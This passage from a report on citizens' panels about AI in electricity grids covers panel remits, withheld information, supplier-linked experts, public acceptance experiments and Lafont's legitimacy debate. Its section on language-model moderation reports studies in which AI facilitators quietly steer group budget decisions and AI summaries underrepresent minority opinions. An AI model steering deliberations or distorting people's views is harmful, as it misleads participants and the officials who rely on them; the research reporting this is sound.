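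Involve's *Clear purpose*, a British standard for assemblies, requires sponsors to declare at the start what members cannot change. This prevents false hopes but does not justify the limit. Members in Finland and Snohomish County added energy storage and environmental concerns that their sponsors had not asked about, which is evidence that a right to question the remit produces results. But the remit can also be too wide, as in Climate Assembly UK, where the subject was so broad that members learned less and their recommendations fitted together badly. A sensible compromise is for the sponsor to name the policy area and let members narrow the question once they know something about it.

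Published records help outsiders detect steering, as the Brussels researchers did in their article, though there is little evidence that they deter it. Marx hypothesises that formal rules reduce open interference but move some of it into less visible administrative work, and the experience in Ostbelgien fits this. Organisers should therefore publish drafts, comments and the reasons for changes, as well as the final briefing.

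Ostbelgien is also the clearest case of outside evaluation working in time. Members and academics observing a panel complained that the facilitator steered too much, and the organisers replaced him. The British ruling on the nuclear consultation, by contrast, came too late to affect the decision. An evaluator should attend the panel, be paid by someone other than the organiser, and have had no part in designing the process.

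Requiring decision-makers to answer each recommendation makes cherry-picking visible. Involve expects them to publicly commit to a detailed response, and Ostbelgien's parliament must discuss the recommendations with members and justify any rejection. But local media seldom report on the panels, few members attend the later meetings, and the council has handed the follow-up to officials. Politicians risk little when nobody reads their reasons. A regulator's answers on AI in the grid would carry more weight if the regulator named a responsible person and a date in each one, and if the panel met again to question those answers.

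### Secret facts and suppliers' experts

These safeguards are weaker for infrastructure because operators can lawfully withhold facts. Some of this secrecy is clearly justified, since a list of the power lines whose loss would black out a city would help an attacker. But operators can also use the same rule to hide an embarrassing failure, and panel members cannot tell whether information is being withheld for security or to avoid embarrassment.

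Much of what a panel needs is not secret, however. To set limits on power cuts, members need to know how many households lose supply, for how long and how often, but not where the vulnerable substations are. Engineers can simulate shortages on an invented network that behaves like the real one.

An independent reviewer with security clearance could read the documents that are still withheld. The reviewer could not reveal them but could tell the panel if any of them contradicted the operator's evidence. Members would have to trust the reviewer, so the operator and its critics should both have to agree on the choice. The operator would still have an advantage, but making a false statement would be much riskier.

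Selective disclosure is subtler than secrecy. A supplier that ran ten trials and saw three fail can show a panel only the successes without saying anything false. The remedy is to agree beforehand which trials count and have the supplier hand over all their results.

The people best able to spot such a gap often work for the supplier. Aaronson and Moreno point out that governments tend to rely for advice on academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it, many of whom have ties to its major suppliers. The pool of experts on control-room software is even smaller, consisting of the supplier's engineers, the utility's staff and consultants who may want work from either. This creates the conditions for the information capture that Bagg describes, which choosing panel members by lottery does not prevent.

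Excluding experts with ties to the supplier would leave the panel uninformed, so it should hear them, with their ties disclosed, alongside someone who knows enough to challenge them. That person could be an engineer from a utility that rejected the product, or someone from a rival supplier, whose interest at least opposes the first supplier's. An academic could also do it after a month of access to the software. The utility buying the product would have to secure that access before signing the contract, because the supplier would have little reason to grant it afterwards.

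### When a language model moderates, summarises or drafts

South Korea's panel met in about 48 small groups, so a sponsor who wanted to bias the facilitation would have needed the help of dozens of facilitators. If a language model moderated every group, the sponsor could bias them all with one sentence in the model's instructions. An inspector could read that sentence, unlike a human facilitator's tone of voice. But the experiments so far suggest that a model can steer a group even without instructions to do so.

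Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, put 879 people into online groups of three to divide a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities. Each discussion lasted five minutes. In the larger of two studies, with 225 groups, a Gemini model summarised the discussion, intervened when it detected a problem such as premature agreement, or was absent.

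The model did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high, but it changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less when the model intervened to address problems, and 3.8 points less when it summarised, than when people talked without it. In the transcripts, the model repeated the ways of dividing the money that participants proposed, including unusual ones. This may explain the shift, because when a moderator who seems neutral restates a figure, it becomes a starting point for everyone.

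Participants preferred having the model, often because they felt it included everybody, but the turns were shared no more equally than before. In the summarising version, the model wrote about 186 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote 128. Groups in a citizens' assembly would talk for much longer. The study also had no human facilitator for comparison, and a person might have steered just as much. The analysis of where the money went was exploratory. But the researchers work for Google DeepMind, whose model they were testing, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

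In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), the model could organise the discussion but not make recommendations. Participants valued the help but found the model more distracting than a human facilitator. According to *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), recent live studies, including the charity experiment, show that people like AI facilitators, but that these facilitators rarely improve agreement and quietly steer results.

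AI summaries can also represent some people's opinions less well than others'. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarized thousands of written opinions about public questions. A scoring program trained on people's ratings of summaries estimated how well each summary represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores were lower for people who believed that most Americans disagreed with them than for everyone else, by up to 0.08 on trade tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes lives. There was almost no gap between randomly chosen groups.

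The 0.08 gap is larger than the 0.07 difference in overall score between the best and worst models, so buying a better model would not necessarily close it. The scoring program matched individual human ratings only moderately well, and newer models may do better. The pattern matters for infrastructure because rare comments are often the useful ones. If one resident in a thousand mentions a ventilator, a summary that reports "concerns about reliability" omits the important detail.

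Some faults in AI tools can be reduced. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that summarising a debate in stages reduced the bias caused by a speech's position in it. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, proposes showing participants how the software classified their comments and letting them flag mistakes. He also wants independent tests of whether a tool preserves minority views, and would bar tools that fail from public use.

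A model that drafts a panel's conclusions has the most influence of all. The best known is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which turns members' written opinions into a statement for the group. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A language model writes 16 possible statements.
2. Another model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks one winner from the predictions.
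3. The machine repeats this until it has four winners.
4. The members themselves rank the four, and the voting rule picks the final statement.

Members see four of the 64 drafts, and a model eliminates the other 60 by predicting members' views. If it misjudges somebody with unusual opinions, it may discard the draft that person would have wanted without anyone reading it. A member could also exaggerate her opinion to pull the drafts towards it, much as volunteers can misreport their traits to win a seat.

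*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that over 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and that the statements took account of dissent. But it argues that approval is not enough, and that members must be able to trace and contest how a text represents them. Choosing drafts by predicted approval probably also favours vague ones, as seeking consensus can. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that a human facilitator could edit the drafts before sharing them, which would catch some errors but also give the facilitator more power over the wording.

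DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* sensibly divides the work between people and AI. It treats transcription and translation as nearly harmless, and first summaries and filtered lists of questions as trade-offs, and it advises against handing over facilitation or making sense of what people have said. Translation deserves more caution, because models handle languages with little training data less well, and speakers of those languages may already be the least heard.

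Public bodies are poorly placed to check these tools. Weinberg writes that they depend on private vendors, routinely waive or neglect their rights to audit the software, and have no established international standard to apply, though he gives no figures. An organiser could not test a tool alone, because the charity experiment used 225 groups to measure a shift of a few points, and an assembly of 60 people has only about ten tables. Simulated participants are a poor substitute, since groups of language models behave differently from groups of people. An independent body would have to run the trials with real groups, on questions like the panel's own, before the sponsor buys the tool.

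## Whether people outside the panel accept its result

Almost everyone affected by a panel's result took no part in the panel. Surveys can measure whether these people accept the result, but whether it ought to count for them is a question for political philosophy. A panel can do well on one question and badly on the other. The largest experiments on acceptance concern basic income and transport, so applying their findings to AI in infrastructure is an inference.

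### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont has made the best-known case against letting panels decide. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory*, argues that letting citizens' juries, deliberative polls or assemblies make decisions would reduce the democratic legitimacy of the whole political system. Her later book, *Democracy Without Shortcuts*, starts from the ideal that people should be able to see the laws they live under as their own. When a panel decides, everyone else is left with what Lafont calls "blind deference", because they have to accept the conclusions of strangers they did not elect and cannot remove.

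Choosing panel members by lot does not settle why outsiders should accept their result. A random sample resembles the public at first, but deliberation is supposed to change its members' minds. In Corpus Christi, for example, many participants stopped ranking renewables first. A customer who had not taken part and still preferred wind farms could not know whether deliberating would have changed her mind too.

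*Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont's reply to her critics, distinguishes political, reflective and informational senses of blind deference. Judging by the labels, the complaints are that outsiders cannot control the panel, have not weighed its reasons, and do not know what it heard. Publishing the briefing and the members' reasons helps with the last two but gives outsiders no control.

Other critics worry that panels bypass wider public debate. *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy* sets out Lafont's point that a panel bypasses the public argument that can change the minds of a whole society. *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* contends that citizens have to claim their right to a justification from the authorities, and that panels can undermine this by serving the authorities instead. This applies to advisory panels as well as binding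 ones. If a utility answers a complaint about power cuts by saying that a panel of residents approved the rule, it has said who supports the rule but hasn't given a reason for it.

### Replies to Lafont

Lafont's alternative to blind deference is "full endorsement" of laws by everyone subject to them. Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, replies that nobody can achieve this if it means anything like complete consensus, and that people can reasonably use others' judgement in many ways. For example, a house buyer who reads a surveyor's report and checks who paid for it defers to the surveyor without doing so blindly.

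*Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), published on Equality by Lot, a website that favours selection by lot, suggests pairing a chamber chosen by lottery with an elected one. The public could then scrutinise a bill when it reached the elected chamber. This is a good answer, but it works by giving some of the panel's power to elected politicians, who could block its decisions.

The political theorist Mark Warren favors holding many panels on many subjects, according to an overview of the debate on Deliberative Democracy Digest titled *Democracy without Shortcuts*. People could follow the ones they cared about and choose to trust the others. That suits infrastructure, because few people want to follow the details of dispatch software. But they would need grounds for their trust, such as knowing who sponsored the panel and whether the sponsor had kept its promises to earlier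 panels.

James Fishkin sees the result of a deliberative poll as evidence of what the public would think if it had the time and information. Most people outside the panel pay little attention to policy, so he considers their current opinions a poor guide. His argument works well for a poll that advises officials, because nobody has to obey the result. But it does not show that people outside the panel should treat a prediction of what they would think as what they do think.

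Fishkin also proposes a larger scheme, which he considers more participatory and more deliberative than Lafont's but admits is "elaborate and expensive". One of his proposals is Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which many panels would discuss the same issue. A country is unlikely to hold such a holiday for a topic like grid software.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, goes further than Fishkin and argues in *From citizen-consumers to citizen-legislators* for ordinary people as lawmakers. On this view, a panel member chosen by lottery can represent other people much as an elected politician does. Lafont compares the idea with the populist claim that a leader embodies the people. In both cases, someone speaks for others because of a supposed likeness, without having to answer to them.

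Lafont's objection is a good reason not to let a panel's vote bind a grid operator, but it is much weaker against a panel that advises a regulator. Customers already defer to whoever entered the penalty for cutting off their district, usually without knowing that anyone did. If a panel publishes its reasons and the regulator has to respond to them, customers know more than before, and they can still complain to an official who can change the rule.

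### An assembly on the pace of frontier AI

Landemore has since applied her argument to the most advanced, or "frontier", AI systems. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay published in September, she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, call for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. That month the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both said that development should slow, and had promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Landemore and Tang think the race will continue anyway, because the companies and the governments in Washington and Beijing all fear that their rivals will not slow down.

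They compare the situation to a "stag hunt", a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller meal but a certain one. Let *s* be the value of a share of the stag, *h* the value of a hare, *n* the number of hunters, and *q* the chance, in one hunter's estimate, that each of the others will stay. If the others decide independently, staying is better when

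*q^(n − 1) × s > h*

Suppose there are five hunters, a share of the stag is worth 3 and a hare is worth 2. If *q*, the chance that each other hunter stays, is 90%, staying is worth 0.9⁴ × 3 = 1.97, so the hunter leaves. If *q* is 95%, staying is worth 2.44, so the hunter stays. A small increase in trust keeps the hunters together, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Landemore and Tang's essay treats the AI race as a stag hunt, in which the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe and the hare is the lead a company or country gains by racing on. They conclude that the players need verification and a witness all sides believe, rather than a world government to force them to cooperate. Evaluators that companies hire, and that judge by the companies' own risk thresholds, cannot reassure a rival government.

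The argument depends on every player preferring a shared slowdown to a lead. If a government values the lead at 4 and the slowdown at 3, it will race even when it is certain the others would stop. Landemore and Tang assume that a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A witness who confirms that rivals have slowed down would not persuade a government that considers this risk small to slow down too.

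An assembly would also be poorly suited to verifying companies' conduct by itself. The essay *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* describes assemblies as badly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. Lay members could not tell from a company's records whether it had secretly trained a larger model. Rival governments would still have to trust the evaluators, and the assembly would mainly help by giving the evaluators an employer other than the companies.

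The US government might not accept the membership either. If an assembly of 1,000 people matched the world's population, about 170 members would come from China and 40 from the United States. Lafont's objection is also most serious for a global assembly, because there is no elected world parliament to provide the check that Equality by Lot proposed for national panels.

A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore had suggested a faster start, in which AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should not do, and would draft a global statement of principles within months. Live online deliberation would improve the draft, and national assemblies and a global assembly would later confirm, amend or replace it. She concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, that AI models often hold more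 extreme values than the average person, and that a few companies would control the models.

Her defence is that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of discarding them. But women won the vote through decades of organising, which a temporary panel cannot do. This supports the objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* to research that concentrates on lotteries and deliberation. The paper recommends studying lasting publics and how AI might change them.

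### What outsiders say when researchers ask them

People may trust panels more than politicians without trusting them much. In a YouGov poll of April 2025, most supporters of each of Britain's four main political tendencies trusted a citizens' assembly more than parliament to decide policy in their interest (Pope, 2025, *Governments are floundering. Can citizens' assemblies help*). In the United States, Már and Gastil (2021) found that respondents were on average uncertain about panels or inclined to distrust them.

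Experiments are more informative, because they show otherwise similar people different accounts of how officials reached a decision. Jacobs and Kaufmann, in *The right kind of participation*, found that people considered a process with a panel more legitimate than one without public participation, but no more so than one in which participants selected themselves. A utility that only wanted acceptance could therefore hold an open meeting, which is much cheaper. The case for choosing a panel by lottery has to rest on getting a better answer, for instance by hearing from people who would never attend the open meeting.

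Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up*, studied people who do not get what they want, because winners tend to call any process fair. They asked 1,309 Irish adults whether they supported a basic income of €200 a week, then described to each an imaginary decision that went against their view. A third read that no assembly had taken part, a third that an assembly had recommended the opposite of what they wanted and the decision had followed it, and a third that an assembly had agreed with them but the decision had gone the other way. Half read that parliament had made the decision, and half that voters had made it in a referendum.

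In *Can the use of minipublics backfire*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022) showed imitation newspaper articles to 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. In some articles, a panel of 50 people chosen by lot had recommended two ways to spend €10 million on transport, and the government had adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government had decided without a panel.

The table shows how ratings differed from those for a decision made without a panel. The Irish ratings ran from 0 to 10 and the Flemish ones from 1 to 7.

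| | Ireland: process was fair | Ireland: willing to accept | Flanders: process was fair | Flanders: willing to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials or voters followed the panel | +0.96 | +0.58 | +0.64 | +0.45 |
| They did not follow it | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) | −0.64 | −0.53 |

Making a final decision that followed the panel's recommendation raised perceived fairness by about a tenth of the scale in both places. In Ireland, the people who gave these higher ratings had lost in both the assembly and the final decision. This is the best evidence that a panel can make losing easier to accept.

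### When officials ignore the panel

The two experiments had different results when officials rejected a panel's advice. In Flanders, this was worse than having no panel, while in Ireland it was slightly better or made no difference.

Part of the explanation may be what the comparison groups knew. All the Irish respondents had read beforehand that an assembly might consider the question, so those in the group without an assembly knew that none had considered it. That could have lowered their ratings and made even an ignored assembly look good by comparison. The Flemish comparison groups read nothing about a panel. Most people judging a real decision about grid software would be like the Flemish groups, because it would not occur to them that a panel could have been held.

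Van Dijk and Lefevere describe an older experiment that suggests why being ignored is annoying. One person split $20 with another and always kept $17. Recipients who had been able to say something beforehand considered the decision-maker less fair than those who had not.

Even partial success may not help. When the Flemish government adopted one of the panel's two recommendations, ratings were between 0.15 and 0.32 points lower than without a panel. Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this result as exploratory, but it matters because partial adoption is the most common outcome. They cite an OECD review of 55 panels in which officials implemented all the recommendations in about four cases out of ten, some in five and none in one. Combining these proportions with the Flemish fairness ratings gives an average effect of

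*0.4 × 0.64 − 0.5 × (0.15 to 0.32) − 0.1 × 0.64 = +0.03 to +0.12*

on a seven-point scale, which is close to nothing. A study of 39 Spanish consultations of various kinds found full implementation in only one case out of ten and partial implementation in eight. With those proportions the average is a loss of 0.12 to 0.26 points. This is a rough calculation, since the Flemish article described adopting one measure out of two, while a real panel may make dozens of recommendations of unequal importance.

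In an extreme case, the French government rejected 53% of its climate convention's recommendations and weakened or changed another 37%, according to figures that Germann and colleagues cite, leaving about 10% unchanged. Neither experiment can show what happens when a government repeatedly rejects or weakens recommendations. Neither tested whether a good explanation for a refusal softens the reaction, which would be the most useful thing for a regulator to know.

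### The outcome and the members

People's reactions also depend on whether they like the decision. In Flanders, Van Dijk and Lefevere asked respondents to rank eight transport measures before they read the article. When the government followed a panel's advice, people thought the process was fairer, however satisfied they were with the outcome. But this did not significantly increase willingness to accept the decision among those who got the measures they liked least. There may have been too few of them to detect a small effect. When a plan decides who loses power first, acceptance matters most among the people who like the decision least.

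In Ireland, the assembly only had an effect among people who did not trust politicians. People with high political trust rated the process the same with or without an assembly, even when the decision followed its advice. A referendum had a larger effect, raising fairness ratings by about 1.5 points and acceptance by 1.2, and it had a small positive effect among people with high trust too. No regulator could hold a referendum on each change to a utility's software, but the result shows how much people value having a vote themselves.

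Outsiders also support a panel and its conclusions more when they see its members as "people like them", according to Van Dijk, Pow and Marien in *How minipublics can help democracy*. Lafont worries about this kind of likeness because people can feel it without reading the panel's reasons. Because resemblance affects support, a skewed panel is a problem for acceptance as well as accuracy. Germann notes in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* that real panels seldom match the population. His experiment with 1,308 people again found that involving a panel can substantially increase the perceived legitimacy of a decision.

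A panel's size might also affect acceptance, plausibly because a larger panel gives more groups a member they can recognise as one of their own. Neither the Flemish nor the Irish experiment varied the size, and the Flemish one described 50 members in every version with a panel.

Good design may not make outsiders trust a panel more. Már and Gastil gave Americans specific information about how panels worked, and it did not make the panels seem more legitimate. One result suggested that people trusted a panel less when they knew it had heard balanced testimony from both parties. Organisers should still balance the evidence because it protects the panel's judgement, but they should not expect this to increase public trust.

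### When most people never hear of the panel

All these experiments gave respondents a description of the panel, but some did not take it in. Shortly after reading, 22% of the Irish respondents could not correctly recall whether an assembly had taken part, and 40% could not recall the final decision. Outside the experiments, about two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of the assembly that discussed abortion, one of the most widely reported panels anywhere. A panel on grid control software would get far less attention. It therefore made sense for Joss to ask the Danish public whether they knew of consensus conferences at all.

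If 5% of a utility's customers heard of its panel, and each of them reacted like the Irish respondents whose assembly prevailed, average perceived fairness would rise by about 0.05 points out of 10, too little for an ordinary customer survey to detect.

The risk of ignoring a panel's advice is larger than the benefit of following it, because people are more likely to hear about the panel when something goes wrong. In an invented example, 2% of customers learn of a panel whose advice the utility follows, but 40% learn of one whose advice it ignored before a serious blackout, because journalists find the report. If the fairness gain and loss per person were the same size, as in the Flemish experiment (0.64 points), the average loss across all customers would be 20 times the average gain. Anger about the blackout itself would probably matter more than either. But a utility that has not decided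 whether it will take the advice has little to gain in public acceptance by asking for it.

The case for a panel on low-visibility decisions must therefore rest mainly on the quality of its advice and the legitimacy of the decision, which does not depend on how many people have heard of the panel. A customer who loses power and asks why should be able to find the rule, the panel's arguments for and against it, and the regulator's answer to each recommendation. She may still be angry, but she can then challenge a particular argument or official.

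Panels can also inform people who do not trust them. In several American states, panels of voters have studied a ballot measure and written a short statement for other voters, a process called the Citizens' Initiative Review. Már and Gastil found that panels could improve voters' knowledge more than an official pamphlet did, and that this depended little on whether the voters trusted the panel. In *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics*, Ársælsson and Gastil (2025) examine thirteen such experiments to see whether some social groups learn more than others. Electricity customers have less reason to read a statement than voters who have a ballot to fill in, so a statement enclosed with an electricity bill would probably teach them less.

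A utility can reach some people outside the panel more directly, because it knows which districts its software would cut off first. It could send those households the rule and the panel's reasons, and let them object to the regulator before the rule takes effect. These households are asked to accept the most, and a lottery gives them few seats on the panel, as it did people living near South Korea's reactors.
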